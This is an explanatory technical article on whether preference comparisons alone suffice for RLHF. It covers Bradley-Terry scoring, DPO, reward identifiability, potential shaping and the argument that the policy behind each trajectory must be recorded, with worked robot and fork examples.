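# Is preference data enough for RLHF, or must we know which policy produced the behaviour?

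## How policies are trained from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In the most common form, a person called the rater picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what raters pick. Developers train chatbots this way, and researchers apply the same methods to simulated robots. The record of a judgement usually holds only the two pieces of behaviour and the rater's choice, but some researchers now argue that training also requires information about what generated the behaviour.

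A robot arm has to lift a block and place it in a bin. In one short clip, the arm is run by a skilled controller that always succeeds. In another, it is run by a poor controller that grasps well but then tends to drop the block, and succeeds one time in five. A rater watches both clips and reports only that the first is better. The training algorithm receives the clips and that one choice. Nothing in this data indicates that two different controllers were used, or that one of them would probably have dropped the block a second after the clip ended.

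### States, policies and values

A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the gripper and the block. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as closing the gripper. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s; both controllers are policies. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A clip shows a *segment*, which is part of a trajectory, and the policy that generated it is its *behaviour policy*. A *reward* is a number for a single step, such as 1 when the block lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. RLHF algorithms assume that the rater's choices reflect a reward that nobody has written down.

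The *value function* V^π(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onwards if policy π chooses the actions. When the arm is above the block, this value is 0.2 for the poor controller, which earns a reward of 1 in one of every five attempts. The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the total reward to expect if the robot first takes action a in state s and then follows π. V\* and Q\* are the same quantities for an optimal policy π\*, meaning that no other policy has a higher value than π\* in any state. V\*(s) is 1 when the arm is above the block, because the skilled controller never fails.

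### Turning choices into probabilities

Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the algorithms predict the probability of a choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score S and makes the probability of preferring item 1 a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(S_1 - S_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

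To learn the scores, an algorithm adjusts them until the choices raters made become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the model assigns a choice a probability of 0.73, that choice adds 0.31 to the loss. The opposite choice would have added 1.31, so confident mistakes contribute most to the training signal.

### Two training routes

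The older route first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues ran both stages at once on Atari games and simulated robots. Their system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's trajectories, and contractors compared them. A neural network learned a reward for each step, which was summed over a clip to give the clip's score S, while the policy trained against the network's current predictions. The policy kept changing as it learned, so the database filled up with clips from many versions of it. Each entry recorded the two clips and the contractor's choice, but not which version had made each clip.

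For language models the prompt x plays the part of the state and the whole answer y is the action. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers, then sample pairs of answers from it, collect raters' choices and fit a reward model r to them. Reinforcement learning then solves

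$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The second term penalises the new policy for drifting from a fixed *reference policy* π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and it also keeps the policy from giving only a single high-scoring answer.

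Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the problem above, namely that its solution has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other one:

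$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference and halved the probability of the rejected answer. The model then predicts the rater's choice with probability 0.80 if β is 1, but only 0.53 if β is 0.1, in which case the loss keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart. This effect is strongest on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

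In the DPO loss, π_ref anchors the policy and need not be the model that wrote the answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint remains in DPO only through this term. In the basic recipe, π_ref is also the source of the answers, because developers sample both answers from it. When someone reuses a public dataset, the answers may come from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues then set π_ref to the model that generated the answers if they can get it, and otherwise train a substitute on the preferred answers, which they say reduces the mismatch with the true generator. They therefore considered where the answers came from, but their loss allows only one source per dataset, not a separate source for each answer. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same model for both roles as training proceeds. In each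 round, the policy from the previous round becomes the new reference and also generates new answers for comparison.

The direct route also works for tasks with many steps. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) train robot policies on pairs of segments, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. They can do this because they assume a different score from the one Christiano and colleagues assume.

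### Three scores a rater might be using

The Bradley-Terry formula does not specify what S is. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write a segment's score as the sum of some function g over its steps, and leave g open. Changing g changes the meaning of whatever the algorithm learns, even though the data and the loss can stay the same.

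The table gives three candidates for g and their values for a one-step clip in which both controllers close the gripper on the block from the same state.

| Score | Value of one step | What it measures | Skilled controller | Poor controller | Contains π? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | r(s,a) | Reward collected inside the clip | 0 | 0 | No |
| Optimal advantage | Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) | Loss from the action if everything after it is optimal | 0 | 0 | No |
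| Behaviour-policy regret, negated | Q^π(s,a) − V\*(s) | Loss from the action if the behaviour policy carries on | 0 | −0.8 | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues' system scores each segment by its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where a segment starts and ends. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1, and one two-step segment moves straight towards the goal while the other moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If segments are scored by the sum of their optimal advantages instead, the first gets 0 and the second gets −4, because it wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The predicted probability of preferring the first segment then rises to 0.98. In another example, one clip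 shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the impact, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip, because the scrape reduces the reward and the crash happens outside the clip.

Optimal advantage fixes these cases by accounting for what happens after the clip ends, assuming an optimal policy takes over. Hejna and colleagues build on it, using a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action equals a constant times log π\*(a|s). This makes their direct route possible, because an algorithm can put the log-probabilities of the policy it is training into the Bradley-Terry formula.

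Behaviour-policy regret also counts what happens after the clip, but assumes that the same controller keeps acting. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) propose it as the right score for robot data in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, with a KL penalty towards a reference policy. Closing the gripper was the right action for both controllers, so optimal advantage cannot distinguish the two clips. Behaviour-policy regret can, because the poor controller will probably drop the block. A gap of 0.8 between the scores gives a probability of 0.69 that the rater prefers the skilled controller's clip. The gap grows over a longer clip, because every step before the drop adds the same expected loss. Behaviour-policy regret is the only one of the three scores with π in its formula,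 so an algorithm that uses it needs some information about the policy that produced each segment. It also assumes that the rater takes into account what happens after the clip, which a rater who sees only the clip would have to guess.

Papers in this literature use "regret" for two different quantities. Knox and colleagues and Hejna and colleagues use it for V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), the negative of the optimal advantage. Cho and colleagues use it only for V\*(s) − Q^π(s,a), and insist that the two quantities differ. They are equal when the behaviour policy is optimal, as in the skilled controller's column.

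### What a policy label can be

Information about the policy could mean several things. The simplest is the policy's name, such as "controller B" or a particular version of a chatbot. A name lets an analyst group segments by source, but it does not provide Q^π or any other number in a loss. To compute those numbers, someone must still have the policy and be able to run it.

Cho and colleagues add a fourth item to the triple that Christiano and colleagues store: the pair of policies that produced the two segments. They describe each policy by its action probabilities, meaning how likely it was to take the actions it took in the states it met. Old datasets often lack this item, so for those they use a *pseudo-label*, which assumes that a deterministic policy produced the segment and gave each observed action a probability of 1. A pseudo-label needs no new information, so it cannot distinguish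 a controller that grasped the block reliably from one that got lucky.

Rankings of whole policies provide a different kind of information. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method by Ibarz and colleagues that adds human demonstrations to the comparison data and assumes that a human trajectory always beats the agent's, so the source of each trajectory determines the preference and no rater has to compare the pair. Theorists rank policies in a related way when they define a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Such rankings show which policy is better overall, but not what the poor controller was likely to do after it had closed the gripper, which behaviour-policy regret depends on.

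Cho and colleagues focus mainly on *offline* learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. If many policies contributed to that dataset and nobody recorded which policy produced each clip, a bad outcome might reflect a bad policy or bad luck in the environment, and the clips alone may not show which. The researchers therefore ask whether preference data from diverse policies can "sufficiently guide sequential decision-making", or whether the algorithm needs additional information.

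## Theory: what comparisons reveal about a reward

Even if raters compared every possible pair of clips any number of times, and their choices followed the assumed model exactly, the data might not be enough to recover the reward behind those choices. A reward is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. When a reward isn't identifiable from comparisons, collecting more of them doesn't help, because several rewards fit all of them equally well.

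What counts as an answer depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, and an application as a function g that turns a reward into something useful, such as an optimal policy. Data of type f cannot separate two rewards R and R′ when f(R) = f(R′). This does no harm as long as

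$$f(R) = f(R') \;\Rightarrow\; g(R) = g(R')$$

To get a good policy for the environment the clips came from, a developer only needs a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Many wrong rewards have this property, but fitting the comparisons perfectly doesn't guarantee it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to tasks with several goals. It first describes all rewards that produce the same comparisons, then checks which guarantees still hold.

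### Adding a constant to every step

The standard model, in which raters judge by partial return, can fail the test in a simple example. A robot on a grid loses 1 for every step and gains an extra 10 for the step that reaches the goal, where the episode ends. From two steps away, going straight to the goal earns 8, and wandering for 20 steps first earns −12. If 2 is added to the reward of every step, going straight earns 12 and wandering for 20 steps first earns 32. A robot that never reaches the goal can then collect reward forever, so the best policy changes from finishing quickly to wandering.

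The raters' choices don't reveal the change. A two-step clip that reaches the goal scores 8 under the original reward and 12 under the new one, while a two-step clip of wandering scores −2 under the original and 2 under the new one. The gap is 10 both times, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap. In general, adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes a clip's score by c times its length, so the gap stays the same whenever the two clips are equally long. Knox and colleagues (2022) use this to prove that partial return does not generally identify the optimal policies when episodes can vary in length.

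If every trajectory from a given state has the same length, the constant raises all returns equally, so the best policy stays the same. Christiano and colleagues, among others, trained on fixed-length episodes. Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice became common partly because partial return works so badly without it.

Another remedy is to let the robot sit in the end state, with a reward of 0 for each further step. A two-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step now scores −1 + 10 + 0 = 9, which is 11 more than a clip of wandering. If someone adds 2 to the ordinary steps but not to the sitting steps, the gap shrinks to 9, so the constant affects the rater's choices and the data contain information about it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding segment pairs that help identify the constant led to near-optimal behaviour more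 often, with both synthetic and human preferences.

Skalse and colleagues reach a much more favourable result for partial return because they allow comparisons between segments of any length, including an empty one. An empty segment scores 0, so the probability of preferring a one-step segment with reward r is σ(r), and we can calculate r from it. They prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward of every transition that can happen. This doesn't contradict Knox and colleagues, who pair segments of equal length. But it's unclear how a human rater would compare a short segment with an empty one.

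Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Comparisons of one-step clips also contain no information about γ, because the partial return of such a clip is just its immediate reward, whatever γ is. Yet the best action can depend on γ. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another leads to a reward of 3 two steps later. The delayed reward is worth 2.43 if γ is 0.9, but only 0.75 if γ is 0.5, so the second action is better in the first case and the first action is better in the second.

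This applies to chatbots, since developers treat a whole answer as one action. Knox and colleagues (2023) observe that developers train models for long conversations as if γ were 0, so only the current answer counts. They call this choice unexplained, and show that it would make sense if raters were judging by optimal advantage, which already includes an answer's effect on the rest of the conversation.

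### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never affect the best policy. In *potential shaping*, someone chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ must be 0 in every state where an episode ends. Each step adds the potential of the state it enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves, so over an episode all the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

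On the grid, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, and set γ to 1. The penalty for a step towards the goal falls from 1 to 0, and the penalty for a step away rises from 1 to 2. From two steps away, going straight earns 10 instead of 8, and wandering for 20 steps first earns −10 instead of −12. Every route from that start gains 2, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, as Skalse and colleagues recount, that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

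The requirement at end states also explains why the robot loiters. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, adding a constant to every step is potential shaping with the same Φ in every state. If the task can end, Φ must be 0 at the end states, so adding the constant is no longer potential shaping.

Shaping changes a segment's partial return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where n is the segment's length, so comparing segments with different starts or ends can reveal part of the potential Φ. For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the reward up to shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and up to the rewards for transitions the policy can never reach. Neither ambiguity affects the optimal policy. With a known discount factor and unlimited data of this kind, preferences are enough to train on without any policy label, provided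 that raters judge by partial return.

### Why error-free raters reveal less

These results also require raters to make mistakes, at a rate that depends on the gap between the two clips' scores. A rater who never errs always chooses the better clip, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the choices reveal the order of the scores but not the distances between them. In the Bradley-Terry model, each frequency of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 corresponds to exactly one score gap. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves this as the first step of its identifiability result. With several raters of unknown reliability, the frequencies reveal only each gap multiplied by the rater's reliability.

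Knox and colleagues show how this can hide the best action. In their example, a safe action always gives 0, while a risky action loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some positive amount. The risky action is better than the safe one if the win is 11, since it then averages 0.5, but worse if the win is 9, since it then averages −0.5. In both cases, an error-free rater who judges by partial return ranks a winning clip above a safe clip and a safe clip above a losing clip.

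With Bradley-Terry noise, the rater would mistakenly prefer the safe clip to the winning one about 17 times in a million if the win is worth 11, and about 123 times in a million if it is worth 9. Detecting that difference would take far more than a few thousand labels, though it would be possible with unlimited data. A less consistent rater would be more useful here. If all the scores shrank to a tenth of their size relative to the noise, the error rates would be 25% and 29%, and a few thousand labels could be enough to distinguish them.

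The problem can arise even without chance in the environment. Suppose a robot can leave through a door for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better than the door if each of its steps gives −4, but worse if each gives −6. In both cases, an error-free rater comparing one-step clips prefers either step of the detour to the door. Knox and colleagues construct tasks of this type for every fixed clip length.

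Skalse and colleagues find that most common data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment, with the notable exception of error-free comparisons of segments. They warn that the positive result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Many other patterns of error would not reveal reward sizes, and a tired or distracted person may not err in proportion to how close two segments are in reward.

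Allowing the noise to vary creates new ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that learns both an average score for each answer and how much that score varies. Pairwise preferences don't identify this model, because shifting all the averages together, or multiplying the averages and the spreads by the same positive number, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Two extra labels per answer, each giving the probability that the answer's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, make both quantities identifiable. These labels add information about the answer that comparisons lack, but none about the policy that wrote it.

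Raters could also compare gambles. If an error-free rater chose between the safe clip and a coin flip over the winning and losing clips, the choice would show whether the win is worth more than 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all such gambles determine the reward up to three kinds of change: multiplication by a positive number, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. None of these affects the optimal policy.

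### Scoring by optimal advantage

The risky action is no longer a problem if raters judge by optimal advantage, because the order of the clips alone then reveals the best action. When the win is 11, the winning and losing clips both score 0, because the risky action was the right choice however it turned out, and the safe clip scores −0.5. When the win is 9, the safe clip scores 0 and both risky clips score −0.5.

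Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general. Optimal actions have an optimal advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one, so segments made up entirely of optimal actions tie for the highest rank. If the data cover every possible segment, these top-ranked segments contain all the optimal actions and no others, and a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only those actions. The proof holds with or without noise, and even if the discount factor is unknown. Adding a constant to the reward is not a problem either, because any constant that changes the optimal policy also changes the ranking of segments.

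The theorem makes strong assumptions. Every pair of segments of a given length must appear in the data infinitely often, and raters must recognise an optimal action when they see one, which Knox and colleagues admit is less likely where the raters lack expertise. They tested separately, in an experiment with human raters, whether people judge this way at all.

The theorem also does not cover behaviour-policy regret. Under that measure, the poor controller's correct grasp of the block scores −0.8, so optimal actions no longer all share the highest score. The proof then fails unless something else in the data accounts for the controller.

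### Mistaking optimal advantage for reward

Most systems nevertheless assume that raters judge by partial return. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues ask what such a system learns if its raters judge by optimal advantage instead. The loss is the same under both assumptions, so the learned function used as a reward is an estimate of the optimal advantage. Reinforcement learning then adds up values that already account for the future.

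With a perfect estimate, this mistake doesn't change the optimal policies. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so a policy gets the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking the best action. The optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*. Reinforcement learning also becomes easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience even with a learned estimate than with the true reward. They suggest that this may explain why methods based on partial return work so well even though partial return describes people poorly.

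The trouble comes from errors in the estimate. The comparisons still leave a constant undetermined, so the highest value in a state may not be 0. If the robot can move in a loop that collects a positive total, it does best by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it does best by finishing, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, comparing reinforcement learning on the learned function with choosing the action that has the highest value. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode moved the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way. They conclude that partial return is unsafe to rely on because an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

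Direct training avoids this failure by using a policy's log-probabilities. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so nobody can add a constant to all the log-probabilities. With a limited dataset, though, some shifts are still possible. As Cho and colleagues recount, Hejna and colleagues noticed that their loss doesn't change if the scores of both segments shift equally. A policy can therefore make all the recorded actions less likely and move the probability to unrecorded ones. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving the rejected segment less weight in the loss.

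### When the reward has to work elsewhere

Comparisons based on optimal advantage can omit information that a developer needs to reuse the learned reward in a new environment. Suppose an action wins 10 or loses 10 with equal odds. Its average reward is 0, the same as if it always gave 0. Replacing one reward with the other changes no action value under any policy, so it changes neither optimal advantage nor behaviour-policy regret, and a developer cannot use comparisons based on those scores to tell the two rewards apart. Comparisons based on partial return do separate them, because a winning clip would beat a losing one. If the action wins 90% of the time in a new environment, the first reward averages 8 and the second still averages 0.

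Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If the data depend on the reward only through action values, the learned reward could be anything wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. Data from more than one setting can help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies learning a reward from someone's actions instead of comparisons. It shows that actions under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

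### All the rewards behind one policy

Cho and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. They start with a policy π\* and ask which rewards would make it optimal. Like Hejna and colleagues, they include a bonus for varied actions, weighted by a constant α. Their Lemma 3.2 gives the complete set:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta(s')\right]$$

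Here β is any function of the state, unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. The expectation is over the possible next states s′.

With the bonus, the optimal policy satisfies Q\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s) + V\*(s). The action value Q\*(s,a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting that discounted value from both expressions gives the formula above, with β = V\*. Conversely, any choice of β gives a reward for which π\* is optimal and β is the value function. The terms containing β are potential shaping with Φ = −β, averaged over the next state.

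Without the bonus, the set of rewards would be larger. Making a bad action even worse doesn't change which action is best, so an ordinary optimal policy doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. With the bonus, π\* gives every action some probability, with less for worse actions, so the probabilities reveal the differences between actions and leave only β undetermined.

Cho and colleagues present the lemma as an improvement on Rafailov and colleagues, who showed that every policy is optimal for some reward but did not describe all such rewards. Cao and colleagues had already described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal in this setting in 2021. Several recent works on learning from demonstrations contain versions of the result. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a convention to select one reward from the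 set, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a textbook account. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where the reward is also undetermined for behaviour that the optimal policy never shows.

Cho and colleagues also use the lemma in Corollary 3.5, which states that behaviour-policy regret does not depend on β. Shaping changes the value of a state and all its action values by the same amount, whichever policy is acting. In the block example, V\* is 1 and the poor controller's action value is 0.2. If shaping adds 5 to both, they become 6 and 5.2, and the regret is still 0.8. An algorithm that scores segments by regret therefore never has to choose β. According to Cho and colleagues, a version of DPO for multi-step tasks implicitly sets β to 0, although other choices might make training more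 stable.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* proves the same result with a KL penalty, replacing log π\* with log(π\*/π_ref). It argues that β matters in practice when data are limited, because a large β keeps a model close to the answers in its data and a small β lets it move further from them. But for complete answers to the same prompt, with no discounting, β cancels because the terms for successive steps add up to the value at the prompt, which both answers share. The concern therefore applies mainly to comparisons of unfinished answers.

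The corollary is a reason to prefer behaviour-policy regret to partial return, but not to optimal advantage, which is also unaffected by shaping. The corollary also assumes that π\* is known. The regret of every action is fixed once π\*, α, the environment and the behaviour policy are given, but in training the algorithm has to find π\*. Any two candidates for π\* each have a well-defined regret, and the data can be used to choose between them only if they imply different choices on pairs that raters compared. For example, if no clip shows a block that has fallen on the floor, it may be impossible to learn from the comparisons how best to pick it up.

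## Theory: when the policy behind a trajectory matters

If raters take into account how a policy would have continued after a clip, their choices depend on something the clips don't show. Cho and colleagues argue that RLHF algorithms then misinterpret the choices because of an error they call *likelihood mismatch*, in which the algorithm computes the probability of each choice as if the optimal policy had produced both clips.

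### The argument for likelihood mismatch

Cho and colleagues illustrate the error with two states, s₁ and s₂, and data from two policies. In the optimal policy's trajectory, s₁ scores +20 and looks better than s₂, but in a poor policy's trajectory, s₂ scores +10 and looks better. An algorithm with policy labels can analyse the two policies separately and infer that the poor policy fails to make use of s₁. Without labels, the comparisons appear to come from a single policy, with s₁ winning some and s₂ winning others. The algorithm then attributes the conflict to randomness in the environment and may rank s₂ above s₁.

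Cho and colleagues mainly criticise the method of Hejna and colleagues, which scores segments by optimal advantage. They argue that this score ignores which policy produced a trajectory and so treats every trajectory as if it came from an optimal policy. In a summary for general readers, they write, more strongly, that current approaches often assume the examples are "perfectly optimal".

Optimal advantage assumes that raters score each action as if an optimal policy would take over afterwards. The actions in the clip need not be optimal, and if a robot throws a block on the floor, that action gets a low score. If raters do score this way, it doesn't matter which policy produced the clip. Likelihood mismatch arises only if they instead judge an action by how the policy that took it would have continued.

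### A fork in the road

Cho and colleagues don't specify how much of the data in their illustration comes from each policy, and the algorithm's result depends on these proportions. Suppose a robot at a fork can go left or right. Going right is always worth 10. The best plan is to go left and continue well, which is worth 20, but going left is worth 0 under a poor policy that always takes a wrong turn later. Each clip ends just after the fork, so clips from an expert policy and from the poor policy look the same.

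Suppose also that the rater scores clips by behaviour-policy regret, and that the Bradley-Terry model multiplies all scores by 0.1, so a gap of 10 counts as 1. Both clips start at the fork, so V\* cancels and only Q^π matters. When the expert is in control, the rater prefers left with probability σ(1) = 0.73. When the poor policy is in control, the probability is σ(−1) = 0.27. If the poor policy produced 80% of the pairs, the overall rate is

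$$0.2 \times 0.73 + 0.8 \times 0.27 = 0.36$$

Right wins almost two-thirds of the comparisons, so an algorithm without labels picks right, which is the wrong action. Left's win rate of 0.36 corresponds to right being worth 5.7 more than left, but left is worth 10 more if the robot continues well. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.36 more precise. With these numbers, the algorithm picks the wrong action whenever the poor policy produced more than half of the pairs.

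In another possible world, the expert produced all the data and going right is worth 5.7 more than going left. Left would win 36% of comparisons there too. The two worlds produce the same data but have different best actions, so the data fails the test that Skalse and colleagues set for a useful data source.

Knowing the proportions wouldn't help either. Suppose a developer knows that 80% of the pairs came from the poor policy, but not which ones. The expert's pairs contribute between 0 and 0.2 to the overall rate of 0.36. Whatever they contribute, the poor policy's pairs can make up the rest with a rate between 0.20 and 0.45, so the expert's comparisons could favour left or right by any margin.

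### "MDP indistinguishability"

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* calls this problem *MDP indistinguishability*. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes a task by its states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The paper credits Cho and colleagues with showing that likelihood mismatch can make it impossible to tell different MDPs apart using preference data alone.

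In their preprint, Cho and colleagues support this with the illustration of s₁ and s₂, but they don't use the phrase or prove a theorem about it. In their conference slides, they contrast a "Ground-Truth MDP" with an "Estimated MDP without policy label", but state only one theorem, a formula for the gap between Q\* and Q^π. In the proceedings abstract, they claim only that existing methods estimate likelihoods inaccurately.

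The fork proves that indistinguishable MDPs exist if raters judge by behaviour-policy regret, but not that they are common. A richer set of comparisons can reveal the mixture of policies. Suppose the robot can also stop at the fork, which is always worth 0. Right beats stopping 73% of the time, whichever policy is in control. Left beats stopping 88% of the time under the expert and 50% of the time under the poor policy, or 58% overall.

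If one policy had produced all the clips, the gaps between the scores would have to add up. Left would be 5.7 below right, and right 10 above stopping, so left would be 4.3 above stopping and would win 61% of the time. The actual rate is 58%, so no single policy fits all three comparisons. Several thousand labels for each pair of actions could reveal this mismatch, but they wouldn't show which clips the expert produced. A rater whose mistakes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model could cause the same mismatch.

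Policy labels don't always solve the problem either. Cho and colleagues write that labels let the model evaluate each policy's preferences separately and so discover that a policy is suboptimal. This may not work if the labels are only names. Suppose left wins 73% of comparisons on policy A's clips and 27% on policy B's. These results fit the original fork, with A as the expert, but they fit equally well if left is always worth 10, while right is worth 0 under A and 20 under B. In that case, B is the better policy and the best action is to go right.

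Comparisons between the two policies' clips would distinguish the original fork from the alternative. A clip of A going left beats a clip of B going right 73% of the time in the original fork, but only 27% of the time in the alternative. Action probabilities could also help. If A and B behave identically after going right, then going right can't be worth 0 under one policy and 20 under the other. A developer who knows which policy succeeds more often could also rule out the alternative.

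### How the answer depends on the rater

The fork requires labels only because of how its rater scores the clips. The table shows what happens if the rater scores the same data differently. The expert still produces 20% of the pairs, and the clips still end before the robot collects any reward.

| What the rater scores | Left wins on the expert's clips | Left wins on the poor policy's clips | Left wins overall | Algorithm's choice without labels |
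|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| Best possible continuation | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Left (correct) |
| The generating policy's own continuation | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Right (wrong) |

A rater who judges by visible reward has no basis for a preference here, and a label wouldn't change that. Longer clips would help because they would show the expert taking the correct turn and collecting 20, and the poor policy taking the wrong turn and collecting nothing. An algorithm could then attribute the difference in reward to the turn, which is visible in the data, without knowing which policy took it.

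A rater who judges by the best possible continuation prefers left at the same rate on every clip. Mixing the policies does no harm, because the poor policy's clips contain the same information about the fork as the expert's.

Labels are needed only if the rater judges a clip by how the policy that generated it would continue, and such a rater must know more than the clips show. Clips from the expert and the poor policy look the same, yet the rater prefers left in 73% of one group and 27% of the other. The rater could do this if told which policy was in control, or after watching earlier runs. In Cho and colleagues' robot experiments, a trained network rather than a person supplies the judgements, by estimating the regret of each segment.

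A person who sees only the clips has to guess how the robot would continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* illustrates how much that guess can matter. In its example, a rater compares two unfinished segments, one of which is on the best route. The rater prefers that segment if they expect a good continuation, but may prefer the other if they expect a bad one. The paper uses this example to argue against judging segments by partial return.

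But the paper's formula uses the policy that produced the segment, not the rater's guess about it. Suppose the rater at the fork knows that 80% of the clips come from the poor policy, but can't tell which ones. Going left then seems to be worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the rater prefers it with probability σ(−0.6) = 0.35. The overall rate is almost the same as before, but it is now 0.35 for clips from either policy.

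Adding correct policy labels to this data would not help. An algorithm that assumes the rater knew who was in control would compute a rate of 0.35 from the expert's clips and infer that going right is better even for an expert. Correcting the error would require a record of what the rater expected to happen next. A policy label can replace that record only if the rater knew the policy and predicted its behaviour accurately.

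### Luck is a separate problem

Raters can also favour a worse action because it happened to turn out well. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 70, while a gamble gives 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The gamble gives 60 on average, so the safe action is better. A rater who sees the rewards and always picks the higher one will prefer the gamble in 60% of pairs. An algorithm that treats these choices as judgements of the two actions will learn to gamble.

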